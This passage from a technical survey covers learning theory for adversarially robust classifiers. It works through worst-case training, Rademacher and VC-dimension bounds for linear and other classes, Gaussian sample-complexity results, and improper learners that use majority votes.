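In linear regression, a minimiser of the worst-case loss can fit every output exactly and still have a positive worst-case loss, as it does below the interpolation threshold given earlier. This contradicts Donhauser and colleagues' further claim that worst-case training prevents interpolation because the worst-case loss cannot reach zero at a positive radius.

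### Which trained networks the result covers

Peng and Yang conclude that no change of architecture can make an interpolating network optimally robust. Their corollary for networks assumes that the sum of squared training errors, not just their mean, is at most a constant times σ². This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, with 10,000 observations, a network with an error of 0.1σ on every output has a sum of 100σ², but the lower bound still applies because the network is within a bounded δ of every output. The result does not cover a network whose training stops early enough to leave errors about as large as the noise.

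Worst-case training also prevents interpolation when its radius r is large enough. Suppose that f̂ fits every output exactly and that Xⱼ is within r of Xᵢ. The adversary can move Xᵢ to Xⱼ, where the prediction is Yⱼ, so the worst-case loss at observation i is at least (Yᵢ − Yⱼ)². The noise alone gives this bound a mean of 2σ², whereas the mean worst-case loss of f* is σ² plus a term of order r. If r is small but more than half of the observations have a neighbour within r, f* therefore has a lower average worst-case loss than any exact fit, so a worst-case minimiser over a class that contains f* can't interpolate. With 1,000 uniform inputs on the unit interval, more than half have such a neighbour once r exceeds about 0.00035. When observations have more neighbours within r, the same comparison shows that the minimiser can't stay within any fixed δ of every output.

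At smaller radii, a sufficiently flexible class still lets the minimiser fit every observation whose perturbation set does not overlap any other, so an added error of order n·r^d remains. In the example with 1,000 observations, this added error is of order 0.1 at r = 0.0001, ten times the clean squared error.

In classification, a low worst-case training loss is easier to combine with a low adversarial risk, because the classifier's output only needs to have the correct sign, not match a noisy number. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, prove that linear classifiers from worst-case training can memorise noisy labels and still have near-optimal clean and adversarial risks under moderate perturbations. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, prove a similar result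 for a simplified vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. Its worst-case training loss can be close to zero while its adversarial test error stays small, if the signal is strong enough and the perturbation radius is small relative to the signal. Their data model has noise in the image patches but not in the labels, so the network does not have to memorise wrong labels.

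## Linear classifiers: how the norm brings in the dimension

A linear classifier predicts a label of 1 or −1 from the sign of w·x, where w is a vector of d weights. Training usually minimises a loss that depends on the margin Y(w·X), which is positive when the prediction is correct. An adversary lowers every margin by the same amount. When perturbations are bounded in the ℓ∞ norm, this amount can grow with d even if the Euclidean length of w stays fixed.

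### The worst-case margin loss

The usual losses are functions φ of the margin that never increase, such as the hinge loss max(0, 1 − margin). Shifting the input by Δ changes the margin by Y(w·Δ). By the definition of the dual norm, this change is never below −r‖w‖_*, and some shift of size r reaches that value. The worst-case loss is therefore

φ(Y(w·X) − r‖w‖_*).

For example, if w = (3, −4), X = (2, 1) and Y = 1, the margin is 2 and the hinge loss is zero. With r = 0.2, an ℓ₂ adversary lowers the margin by 0.2 × 5 = 1, from 2 to 1, and the loss stays at zero. An ℓ∞ adversary lowers it by 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, from 2 to 0.6, and the loss rises to 0.4.

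A worst-case perturbation reduces a linear classifier's margin by the same amount for every observation, which makes its effect on Rademacher complexity easy to calculate. With squared loss, the increase in loss depends on the residual.

### The dimension term in the complexity bound

Yin and colleagues consider ℓ∞ perturbations and weights with ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W. Let s₁, …, sₙ be random signs, and write U = Σ sᵢYᵢXᵢ and V = Σ sᵢ. The Rademacher complexity of the worst-case margins is

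(1/n) E max_w [ w·U − rV‖w‖₁ ],

and setting r = 0 gives the clean complexity. The maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima, so the adversary adds at most (r/n) · E|V| · max‖w‖₁. The mean of |V| is at most √n. The largest ℓ₁ norm that the limit on w allows is W·d^(1−1/p), which occurs when all weights have the same size. Hence

worst-case complexity ≤ clean complexity + r·W·d^(1−1/p)/√n.

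The factor d^(1−1/p) is independent of d only when p = 1. For images with d = 784, it is 1 for p = 1 and 28 for p = 2. With W = 1, r = 0.1 and 60,000 images, the extra term is 0.0004 for p = 1 and 0.011 for p = 2.

Yin and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. The worst-case complexity is at least the clean complexity, and at least a constant times the extra term. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) gives a short argument for the second part. The class contains −w whenever it contains w, so replacing w·U with −w·U does not change the maximum above. Averaging the two versions cancels U, so the maximum above is at least the maximum of −rV‖w‖₁. When V is negative, as it is about half the time, this lower bound equals r|V|·W·d^(1−1/p).

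The largest gap between sample risk and true risk over the class controls the excess adversarial risk, so for fixed d the bound on that excess still falls as n^(−1/2). The adversary changes the constant, which may depend on d. The lower bound applies to the largest gap, and the gap for the worst-case minimiser may be smaller.

### Other norms

Awasthi and colleagues extend the calculation to perturbations in any ℓₛ norm. The factor becomes

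max(d^(1−1/s−1/p), 1),

so the dimension drops out whenever 1/s + 1/p is at least 1. They also halve the constant in the upper bound, because the extra term contributes nothing when V is positive. For d = 784, the factors are as follows.

| Perturbation | Limit on ‖w‖₁ | Limit on ‖w‖₂ | Limit on ‖w‖∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ₂ | 1 | 1 | 28 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 28 | 784 |

Awasthi and colleagues conclude that one should limit the weights in the dual norm of the perturbation, or in an ℓₚ norm with a smaller p. Limiting the ℓ₁ norm removes the extra term's dependence on the dimension only if some good classifier relies on few inputs. The table compares classes with the same W, but a classifier with 784 equal weights and Euclidean length 1 has an ℓ₁ norm of 28. An ℓ₁ class needs W = 28 to include it, and the extra term is then as large as it is for the Euclidean class with W = 1.

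The clean term may also grow with d. For p = 2, it is at most W times the root mean square length of the inputs, divided by √n. If a typical pixel has size b, an image has length b√d, so both terms grow as √d and the adversary's term is about r/b times the clean one. The adversary's term grows faster than the clean one only if the length of the inputs grows more slowly than √d.

### Experiments on handwritten digits

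Yin and colleagues tested both predictions on the MNIST images of handwritten digits. With ten classes, the margin depends on the true digit's score relative to each other digit's, which an ℓ∞ adversary lowers by r times the ℓ₁ norm of the difference between the two digits' weight vectors. The researchers trained a linear classifier on 1,000 randomly chosen images with an ℓ₁ penalty on the weights, and repeated this ten times for each combination of radius and penalty. A larger penalty reduced the gap between adversarial training and test error.

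The second experiment had no penalty and varied the number of pixels. Merging each block of 2 × 2 pixels gave images with d = 196, and replacing each pixel of value a with four pixels of value a/2 gave d = 3,136. Every image kept its Euclidean length, and the gap increased with d.

This increase comes from the dimmer pixels rather than from the higher dimension itself. Each pixel in the enlarged images is half as bright, but the adversary can still change it by r. To make the same predictions as before, a linear classifier needs weights with twice the ℓ₁ norm, so training on the enlarged images with radius r is equivalent to training on the originals with radius 2r. If the new pixels had kept the value a, the equivalent radius would have been r, and the extra pixels would have made no difference.

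### Counting errors instead of measuring margins

The norm matters much less if the loss counts errors. Under attack, a linear classifier is wrong on an observation with label 1 if w·X ≤ r‖w‖_*, and on one with label −1 if w·X ≥ −r‖w‖_*. For each label, the inputs that lead to an error form a half-space, as they do without an adversary, and the perturbation only moves its boundary. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) proves that the worst-case error rate on the sample approaches the true rate uniformly over all linear classifiers at the rate √(d/n). The dimension appears because there are d weights to estimate, as in clean training.

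The error count jumps as the weights change, so it is hard to minimise. Dohmatob (2024), in *Consistent Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, instead minimises smoothed versions of it, with less smoothing as n grows relative to d. For any perturbation norm, and under mild conditions on the data, an estimator of this kind reaches the minimax excess adversarial risk for linear classifiers, which is of order √(d/n) up to logarithmic factors. The smoothed problems may become harder to solve as the smoothing decreases.

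### One example for clean accuracy, about √d for robustness

The results so far hold for many data distributions. For a specific distribution, one can calculate how many examples a classifier needs. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, use two normal distributions with opposite means. The label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and

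X = Yμ + σg,

where g is a vector of d independent standard normal variables. The mean vector μ has Euclidean length √d, and the noise level σ is at most c·d^(1/4) for a small constant c.

One example is then enough for a clean error of at most 1%, with high probability, using a linear classifier with weight vector w = YX, the example multiplied by its label. Schmidt and colleagues prove that this classifier also has an adversarial error of at most 1% under ℓ∞ perturbations of size up to ¼d^(−1/4). For perturbations of size r between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼, using the average of YᵢXᵢ over n examples as the weight vector keeps the adversarial error at or below 1% once n is at least of order r²√d.

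Suppose every entry of μ is 1 or −1. With one example, w = μ + σg, where g is a noise vector. On a new input, the margin has a mean of about d and a standard deviation of σ‖w‖₂, or about σ²√d. The mean divided by the standard deviation is √d/σ² = 1/c², which does not depend on d, so a small c gives high clean accuracy. The ℓ₁ norm of w is about 0.8σd, much larger than the ℓ₂ norm, because the noise in every weight adds to it. The adversary therefore reduces the margin by 0.8rσd, which exceeds the mean margin once r is above about 1.25/σ. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√n. To keep the mean margin positive under attack, n must be at least about 0.64r²σ², which is of order r²√d.

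The next table applies the same calculation, without these approximations, to c = 0.6 and r = ¼.

| Inputs d | Noise σ | Clean error, one example | Adversarial error, one example | Examples for 1% adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6 | 0.31% | 72% | 5 |
| 1 million | 19 | 0.28% | Almost 100% | 23 |
| 100 million | 60 | 0.27% | Almost 100% | 172 |

The requirement does grow with d, but the constant is small. With 10,000 inputs, five examples are enough.

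Schmidt and colleagues also prove that no other method can do much better. Let the entries of μ be independent standard normal variables and let σ = c·d^(1/4). If n is at most of order r²√d/log d, every learning algorithm has an expected adversarial error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, almost as bad as guessing.

The proof uses the distribution of μ given the sample, which is normal with mean m. The entries of m have variance n/(σ² + n). The adversary subtracts m from every new input with label 1 and adds it to every input with label −1. After this shift, inputs from both classes have the same distribution given the sample, so no classifier can tell them apart. The adversary can do this if no entry of m exceeds r in absolute value. The largest entry is about √(2 log d) times √(n/(σ² + n)), and requiring this to be at most r gives the stated limit on n. The same shift works against every classifier,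 so the adversary doesn't need to see the fitted one.

This lower bound depends on the normal distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also study inputs whose entries are all 1 or −1. Each entry agrees with the corresponding entry of Yμ with probability ½ + τ, where τ is of order d^(−1/4). One example is again enough for good clean accuracy. For robustness, a linear classifier needs at least order r²d/log d examples, which is about √d when r is close to τ. At radii above 3τ, no linear classifier is robust. But replacing each perturbed entry with its sign restores the original input for any r below 1, so a linear classifier applied to the signs is robust after training on one example.

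### The rate d/n with a weaker signal

When each class is normally distributed, Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, find that the minimax excess adversarial risk is of order d/n for any covariance matrix Σ and any perturbation norm. This seemingly milder rate is of the same order as the rate without an adversary.

The adversary can move each class towards the other by a fixed vector z with ‖z‖ ≤ r. The most damaging z brings the means as close together as possible, measured relative to the noise. The distance that remains,

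S = 2‖μ − z‖, with ‖v‖² = v·Σ⁻¹v,

is the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio. The lowest possible adversarial error is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds S/2, and the minimax excess risk is of order

exp(−S²/8) · d/n,

up to lower-order terms in the exponent. Without an adversary, S is simply 2‖μ‖.

The perturbation norm now matters only through S. Dan and colleagues give an example with independent noise of variance 1 and two possible mean vectors. One has every entry equal to 6/√d, and the other has a single entry of 6 and zeros elsewhere. Both have length 6, so the best clean error is about one in a billion in either case. An ℓ∞ adversary with r = 6/√d can move every entry of the first vector to zero, which raises the best adversarial error to ½. The same adversary shortens the second vector by only 6/√d, which is 0.06 for d = 10,000.

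The lower bound on the excess risk follows from the same shift. An adversary who always uses z turns the problem into a clean one with mean μ − z. Any classifier's excess adversarial risk is at least its excess clean risk in that problem, for which the minimax rate was already known. For the upper bound, Dan and colleagues estimate μ and Σ from the sample, compute z from these estimates and use the weights Σ⁻¹(μ − z). They do not obtain this classifier by minimising the empirical worst-case loss, so their result does not establish a rate for the minimiser of that loss.

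The same order d/n can hide a large factor. For an ℓ₂ adversary and noise of variance 1 in every direction, the adversarial rate exceeds the clean one by a factor of about

exp(r‖μ‖ − r²/2).

(The paper's general formula for the logarithm of this ratio has the wrong sign.) With ‖μ‖ = 3, the factor is 1.3 at r = 0.1 and 12 at r = 1. With ‖μ‖ = 10 and r = 1, it is about 13,000, and reaching the same excess risk takes that many times as much data.

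### Why the two Gaussian results are compatible

Schmidt and colleagues count the examples needed to reach a fixed error, in a problem where n can be far smaller than d. Dan and colleagues study how quickly the excess risk falls to zero as n grows, for a given S. Their rate relies on accurate estimates of μ and Σ, which require n to be much larger than d.

In the first row of the table, the mean vector has length 100/6, or 16.7, relative to the noise. Setting n = 1 in the clean version of Dan and colleagues' rate gives about 10^(−56), but the actual clean error with one example is 0.3%. At r = ¼, the best possible adversarial error is also negligible. More examples are needed only because the estimated weights are noisy, and that need disappears long before n reaches d.

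The two analyses also lead to different classifiers. As n grows, the average of YᵢXᵢ approaches μ, which is the best direction for clean inputs but not always for perturbed ones. Dan and colleagues give an example with 50 input coordinates, r = 0.1 and noise of variance 1. The first entry of μ is 1.1 and the rest are 0.1. The best robust classifier ignores the 49 weak coordinates, because the adversary can cancel them, and has an adversarial error of 15.9%. The classifier based on the average levels off at 19.9%. The averaging classifier is still adequate in the setting of Schmidt and colleagues, where the target is a fixed error of 1%.

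### Labels without noise

If a gap separates the classes, a clean classifier can place its boundary anywhere in the gap, but a robust one must also stay at least r from the data on both sides. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) uses this difference in a construction with d parallel line segments. The label changes once along each segment, at a position that varies between segments. If the gap is only just wide enough, a robust classifier must cross each segment at the middle of its gap, and any displacement leaves part of that segment open to attack. About n/d observations fall on each segment and locate the edges of its gap only to within about d/n of the segment's length, so the adversarial risk is of order d/n. A wider gap allows some displacement, and Dohmatob cites a rate of 1/n for well-separated distributions.

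*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) counts only shifts that preserve the correct label, as *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* does. It derives exact limits for the resulting error as n and d grow together, and tunes the training radius and a ridge penalty jointly.

The choice of error measure matters even when the true boundary is linear. Suppose the inputs are standard normal and an adversary can shift each one by up to 0.1 in ℓ₂ norm. The true classifier has an ordinary adversarial error of 8%, the share of inputs within 0.1 of its boundary, but its label-preserving error is zero because no shift that keeps the correct label can make its prediction wrong. If an estimated boundary is tilted by even a tiny angle, a thin wedge opens between the two boundaries, and the adversary can move about half of those nearby inputs into it without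 changing their correct labels. The estimated classifier is wrong in the wedge, so its label-preserving error is about 4% and does not fall to zero as the estimate approaches the truth.

### When more data widens the gap to clean training

At a fixed radius, more data can also increase the difference between how the clean and worst-case minimisers perform on unperturbed inputs. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove this in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* for two normally distributed classes with independent features, ℓ∞ perturbations and weights between −W and W. The loss is the negative margin, −Y(w·X), so each weight can be found separately.

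Let aⱼ be the sample average of Yᵢ times input j. The clean estimator maximises wⱼaⱼ, so it sets the weight to W or −W according to the sign of aⱼ. The worst-case minimiser maximises wⱼaⱼ − r|wⱼ|, so it chooses the same weight if |aⱼ| is greater than r, and zero otherwise. As n grows, aⱼ approaches the true mean μⱼ. If r is greater than μⱼ, the worst-case minimiser eventually always sets the weight to zero, while the clean estimator becomes more likely to give it the correct sign.

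The following values are for a single input with mean 1, standard deviation 2 and W = 1. Each entry is the expected test loss on clean inputs of the worst-case minimiser minus that of the clean estimator.

| Sample size n | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 |

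For r below the mean, the gap first grows and then closes. Chen and colleagues prove that it keeps growing at least until n reaches

2 log(1/(1 − r/μⱼ)) · (σⱼ/μⱼ)²,

where σⱼ is the standard deviation of the input. This is about 18 for r = 0.9, and it increases without limit as r approaches the mean. For r above the mean, the gap never stops growing. Their theorem gives its limit as 2Wμⱼ, twice the value in the table. That would require the worst-case minimiser to give the input a weight of −W, but a weight of zero has a lower worst-case loss. The error does not affect when the gap grows or shrinks.

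With r = 1.5, the worst-case minimiser also gets worse in absolute terms. Its expected margin on clean inputs falls from 0.30 with one observation to 0.006 with a hundred. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020), a follow-up, finds that more data can improve a robust model's performance on clean inputs, worsen it, or produce double descent.

These results depend on an unusual loss, the negative margin. Larger weights can lower it without limit, so only the bound W keeps the weights finite. With a single input, every positive weight gives the same predictions, so a difference in this loss need not mean a difference in accuracy. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* also finds a large gap between the clean and robust models with this loss, and concludes that the choice of loss matters in worst-case training. But Chen and colleagues saw the same change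 from a shrinking to a growing gap in simulations of linear regression with one input, where the loss does not require a limit on the weights.

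## Classes that clean training learns and worst-case training does not

The zero-one loss of a classifier is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Its worst-case version is 1 if any input in the perturbation set gets the wrong label. Whether clean training works under the zero-one loss depends on the VC dimension v, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If v is finite, the clean minimiser's excess risk is at most of order √(v/n) for every data distribution, or v/n up to a logarithm if some member of the class makes no errors. The worst-case minimiser can fail at every sample size even when v is 1.

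### A class of VC dimension one

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, construct a class of VC dimension at most one on which every proper learner fails. A proper learner must return a member of the class, as the worst-case minimiser does.

A version for two observations shows how the construction works. Six inputs, the centres, lie on a line at 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and r = 1, so no two perturbation sets overlap. The correct label is always 1. The class has one classifier for each of the 15 pairs of centres. Each classifier assigns −1 to two points, one close to each centre in its pair, and 1 to every other input, including the centres. No two classifiers assign −1 to the same point.

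Every classifier labels all six centres correctly, so clean training succeeds whichever one it picks. The class has VC dimension one. To label two points in all four ways, it would need two different classifiers that both assign −1 to the first point, and it contains no such pair.

Under attack, each classifier fails at the two centres in its pair and is safe at the other four. Let X be uniform on four centres chosen at random, so that the classifier for the remaining pair has zero adversarial risk. If the two observations fall on different centres, six classifiers are safe at both and therefore have zero worst-case training loss, but only one of them has zero adversarial risk. Whichever of the six the learner returns, each centre in its pair has probability ½ of being one of the two unseen centres where X can fall, and X falls on each of those with probability ¼. The average adversarial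 risk is therefore 2 × ½ × ¼ = ¼. The other nine classifiers are no better, because each fails at an observed centre.

For n observations, the construction uses 3n centres, classifiers that fail at exactly n of them, and a distribution on 2n of the centres. The learner sees at most half of those 2n centres, and for some choice of the 2n its expected adversarial risk is at least ¼. To get this bound for every sample size from a single class, Montasser and colleagues place the classes for n = 1, 2, 3, … on separate groups of centres and make each classifier wrong at all centres outside its own group, which keeps the VC dimension at one.

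The uniform-gap argument fails here because it needs the sample risk to approach the true risk for every classifier in the class at once. A finite VC dimension of the worst-case losses would ensure this, but on the combined class their dimension is infinite. In the group built for n observations, for any n centres and any subset of them, some classifier fails at every centre in the subset and at none of the other chosen centres. The worst-case losses on this group therefore have VC dimension n, and the combined class contains such a group for every n.

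In this construction, the bad distribution changes with n. Each such distribution has finitely many centres, so the minimiser succeeds once the sample contains them all, but it has no rate that holds for every distribution.

### Half-spaces keep their dimension

In *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) define the adversarial VC dimension, D, as the VC dimension of the worst-case losses. If D is finite, the excess adversarial risk of the worst-case minimiser is at most of order √(D/n), up to a logarithmic factor. They show that for half-spaces, the classifiers that predict the sign of w·x − b, D equals the clean VC dimension, d + 1, when the nearby inputs form any ℓₚ ball.

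We can scale w so that its dual norm is 1. The classifier is then correct under attack when the margin Y(w·X − b) is greater than r. For N labelled inputs, the lists of margins we get by varying w and b lie in a linear space of at most d + 1 dimensions. If N is larger than d + 1, some non-zero vector u is perpendicular to all of these lists, and we can choose its sign so that its entries add up to at least zero. Subtracting r from every margin then gives a list whose inner product with u is at most zero. A classifier that was correct under attack exactly where u is positive would make this product positive, so no such classifier exists. The worst-case losses therefore can't produce every pattern on more than d + 1 inputs.

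The adversarial dimension can also be smaller or larger than the clean one:

| Class | Perturbation | VC dimension | Adversarial VC dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-spaces | Any ℓₚ ball | d + 1 | d + 1 |
| Half-spaces | Unlimited movement along k directions | d + 1 | d + 1 − k |
| Single points of the integer grid | ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 | 1 | Between d and 2d |
| The class of Montasser and colleagues | Balls of fixed radius | 1 | Infinite |

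In the third row, each classifier assigns 1 to one grid point and −1 to all others. It fails on an input labelled −1 that lies in a cube around the point it assigns 1, so the class's worst-case losses are as complex as a class of cubes. Cullina and colleagues prove that their VC dimension is at least d, and it is at most 2d, the VC dimension of axis-parallel boxes. The bound still gives the minimiser a convergence rate for this class, but with d in place of 1.

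*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows more generally that a proper learner exists if two collections have finite VC dimension: the class itself, and the collection containing, for each classifier, the set of inputs whose prediction an adversary can change. Linear predictors with ℓₚ balls meet this condition. For some other perturbation sets, *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) shows that every proper learner fails, even on bounded linear classifiers.

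### Finitely many perturbations

The minimiser is also safe when the adversary has at most k options for each input. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, treat this as a game between a learner, who mixes several classifiers, and an adversary. With probability at least 1 − δ, their learner comes within ε of the best possible adversarial risk if the sample size is of order

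(v·k log k + log(1/δ))/ε².

Montasser and colleagues point out that the same bound covers the worst-case minimiser.

A counting argument reduces the factor k log k to log k. A sample of n observations has at most nk perturbed copies, which a class of VC dimension v can label in at most (enk/v)^v ways. Producing every pattern of worst-case losses takes at least 2ⁿ labellings, so n can be at most of order v log k. With v = 10 and k = 1,000, the adversarial VC dimension is at most 153. Montasser (2026) reports in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* that later work by Attias and colleagues achieved a sample size of order v log k/ε, up to logarithmic factors, when some member of the class has zero adversarial risk.

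Proper learners can't avoid the factor log k in general. In the construction with 3n centres, the number of −1 points near each centre grows exponentially with n. For n = 10, each centre has about 10 million such points near it, and ten observations are still not enough.

Digital images have finite perturbation sets, so the minimiser has a convergence rate for any class of finite VC dimension v. But if each of 784 pixels can move by up to 8 brightness levels in either direction, an image has up to 17^784 versions, and the bound on the adversarial dimension is about 3,200v.

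### Does the failure need unusual perturbation sets?

The 2019 counterexample uses ordinary balls of a fixed radius as its perturbation sets. Its class is unusual because the classifiers make mistakes at isolated points chosen to lie near particular inputs. The construction needs 3n balls that do not overlap. With r = 0.1 and the ℓ∞ norm, only 25 fit around centres in the unit square, which is enough for n = 8. For images with 784 pixels, 5^784 fit, so space is not a practical limit.

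The minimiser can fail even when the region is bounded, as an example in three dimensions shows. Let X be uniform on a line segment, let the correct label be 1, and use Euclidean balls of radius r. Each point of the segment is the centre of a circle of radius r perpendicular to the segment. Every point on a circle is within distance r of that circle's centre and of no other point on the segment. Each finite set F of points on the segment gets a different angle and a classifier that predicts −1 only at the point at that angle on each circle not centred in F. The class consists of these classifiers and the one that always predicts 1.

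This class also has VC dimension one, because no two classifiers share a −1 point. After any sample, the classifier whose F is the set of observed inputs has zero worst-case training loss and an adversarial risk of 1. The minimiser may return this classifier at any sample size, even though the distribution is fixed. A proper learner could still succeed by returning the constant classifier.

The example works only because the −1 points lie at distance exactly r. If we train with balls of radius 1.1r, a single observation rules out every classifier except the constant one. Training with radius (1 + γ)r and testing with radius r is called learning with tolerance γ.

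In a bounded region, tolerance gives the minimiser a convergence rate for any class in which some member has zero adversarial risk at the larger radius. Suppose the region is divided into N cells of diameter at most γr. If a new input shares a cell with an observation, its ball of radius r lies inside that observation's larger ball, where the minimiser makes no mistakes. The expected adversarial risk is therefore at most the probability that a new input lands in a cell with no observation, which is at most N/(en). With the ℓ∞ norm, r = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, this bound is 147/n in the unit square. In 784 dimensions, N is 20^784, which makes the bound too large to be useful.

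Finite VC dimension improves the dependence on d. According to Montasser, *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) had the best earlier bound, a sample size of order v(log v + d log(1 + 1/γ))/ε, up to logarithmic factors. For the minimiser itself, *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) proves a bound that depends on the logarithm of a covering number, under a condition that half-spaces with ℓₚ balls satisfy. Tolerance may not help at all in an unbounded region. The six-centre example does not change if the balls grow to 1.1, because the balls still do not overlap.

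Montasser and colleagues left open whether practical classes of neural networks have a similar gap between proper and other learners.

### Learning outside the class

In the six-centre example, a majority vote of any three different classifiers is correct everywhere, because at most one of them outputs −1 at any point. The vote is the constant function 1, which is not in the class. Montasser and colleagues prove that a learner allowed to return such votes can learn any class of finite VC dimension, for any choice of perturbation sets.

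Suppose some member of the class has zero adversarial risk. The learner computes worst-case minimisers on small subsets of the sample, each with about v observations. It then lists all perturbed copies of the observations, with their labels, and merges the copies on which these minimisers make the same errors, which leaves a finite list.

For any weighting of the listed copies, at least one of the minimisers misclassifies less than a third of the total weight. Such a minimiser can be found by drawing about v copies at random according to their weights and training on the observations they came from. It is correct on the drawn copies, so by the clean theory of VC classes its weighted error on the whole list is below a third with positive probability. Boosting combines such minimisers by repeatedly giving more weight to the copies that earlier ones got wrong and adding a minimiser that does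 well under the new weights. Eventually, at least 5/9 of the votes are correct on every copy, so the majority vote has zero worst-case training loss.

Sample compression turns this into a bound on the adversarial risk. Suppose that m of the observations are enough to reconstruct a classifier with zero worst-case loss on all n. With probability at least 1 − δ, its adversarial risk is at most

(m log n + log(1/δ))/(n − m).

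The other n − m observations act as a test set, and the term m log n accounts for the choice of the m observations. With m = 20 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.14 for n = 1,000 and 0.019 for n = 10,000.

Montasser and colleagues reduce m to order v·v*, where v* is the dual VC dimension, meaning the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and classifiers exchanged. An adversarial risk of ε requires a sample of order v·v*/ε, up to logarithms. If no classifier in the class has zero adversarial risk, the order becomes v·v*/ε². For half-spaces v* is of order v, but for some classes it is 2^(v+1) − 1, which is 2,047 when v = 10.

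### Voting at the clean rate

Two papers removed v* from the sample size in 2026. Montasser's learner trains minimisers on random resamples of the data. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, use random subsets that keep each observation with probability ½. Both learners predict by majority vote. If some member of the class has zero adversarial risk, the vote's adversarial risk is of order v/n for any perturbation sets, which is the best possible rate even without an adversary.

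A single minimiser can be wrong somewhere in many perturbation sets, but the vote is wrong at a perturbed input only if at least half of the minimisers are wrong there. Hanneke and Shaeiri show by counting that this is rare. They leave out each of n observations in turn, and q is the number of times the vote trained on the rest fails under attack on the omitted observation. For each of these q failures, they fix a perturbed input where the vote is wrong. At least half of the minimisers trained without the observation misclassify this input, but every minimiser trained with the observation classifies it correctly. A minimiser trained on a random subset therefore misclassifies, on average, at least a quarter of the q fixed inputs.

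Each such error means that the subset omitted the corresponding observation. At most a share 2^(−q/5) of the subsets can therefore lead to any one pattern with q/5 or more errors. The class can produce at most (eq/v)^v patterns on q inputs when q is at least v, so patterns with that many errors come from at most

(eq/v)^v · 2^(−q/5)

of all subsets. For the average to reach a quarter, they must come from at least 1/16 of the subsets. Both can be true only if q is at most 60v.

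The argument evaluates the classifiers at only q fixed inputs, so the ordinary VC dimension is enough even if the perturbation sets are infinite. The expected adversarial risk of the vote is at most 60v/(n + 1). For v = 1, this bound is below ¼ once n reaches 240, whereas a proper learner's risk can be ¼ or more for any n. When no classifier in the class has zero adversarial risk, Hanneke and Shaeiri choose the voting threshold from held-out data and obtain an excess adversarial risk of order √(v/n).

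The remaining difficulty is computation. The exact vote uses all 2ⁿ subsets, although a random selection of on the order of v* subsets is enough. Montasser proves that, for some classes, no learner can succeed with fewer than v* calls to a routine that returns worst-case minimisers, however large the sample. By contrast, a vote of three minimisers attains the optimal rate in clean learning.

A single member of the class can sometimes replace the majority vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri use the projection number, the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for any finite list of classifiers in the class, some member of the class agrees with the list's majority vote wherever fewer than 1/k of the list dissent. If k is finite, some proper learner has an adversarial risk of order v·k log k/n. In the line-segment example k is 2, so replacing the vote with such a member works even though a single minimiser may fail.

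### Which problems are learnable at all

Finite VC dimension is sufficient for learning under attack, but not necessary. For example, if the adversary can move any input anywhere, only constant predictions can have zero adversarial risk, and one observation is enough to choose between them, even if the class contains every possible classifier.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, give a necessary and sufficient condition for learnability. They build a graph whose vertices are the datasets of size n that some member of the class labels correctly under attack. An edge joins two datasets if they share n − 1 observations and their remaining observations have opposite labels and overlapping perturbation sets. The adversary can move those two inputs to the same point, where any prediction is wrong for one of the datasets. A learner corresponds to a choice of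 direction for every edge, and the best learner spreads the errors as evenly as possible. From this graph they derive a dimension that is finite exactly when the problem is learnable. When some member has zero adversarial risk, the required sample size is this dimension divided by ε, up to logarithmic factors. Montasser's 2026 result implies that the dimension is at most a constant times v.

The optimal learner may need the perturbation sets of inputs outside the sample, which adversarial training never uses. Suppose inputs come in pairs with labels 1 and −1, and a point between the two inputs in each pair is in only one of their perturbation sets. The class can label these middle points in any way. A learner that uses every perturbation set can label them all correctly without any data, but adversarial training labels them arbitrarily for pairs outside the sample. The 2026 voting methods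 have the same limitation, and their guarantees do not cover this example because its class has infinite VC dimension.

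## Neural-network classifiers: bounds and measured gaps

Most theory for neural-network classifiers bounds the gap between adversarial risk and worst-case training loss using limits on the size of the weights rather than the VC dimension. When these limits are fixed, several of the bounds fall as n^(−1/2), the same rate as without an adversary. On real images, however, the measured gap is often large, and the bounds are far larger.

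### Why networks are harder than linear classifiers

For a linear classifier, the dual norm gives the worst-case margin exactly, but a neural network has no such formula. Its worst perturbation differs from one input to the next, and a small change in the weights can move that perturbation to a different part of the perturbation set. Proofs therefore have to bound the worst-case losses of a whole class of networks without computing any of them.

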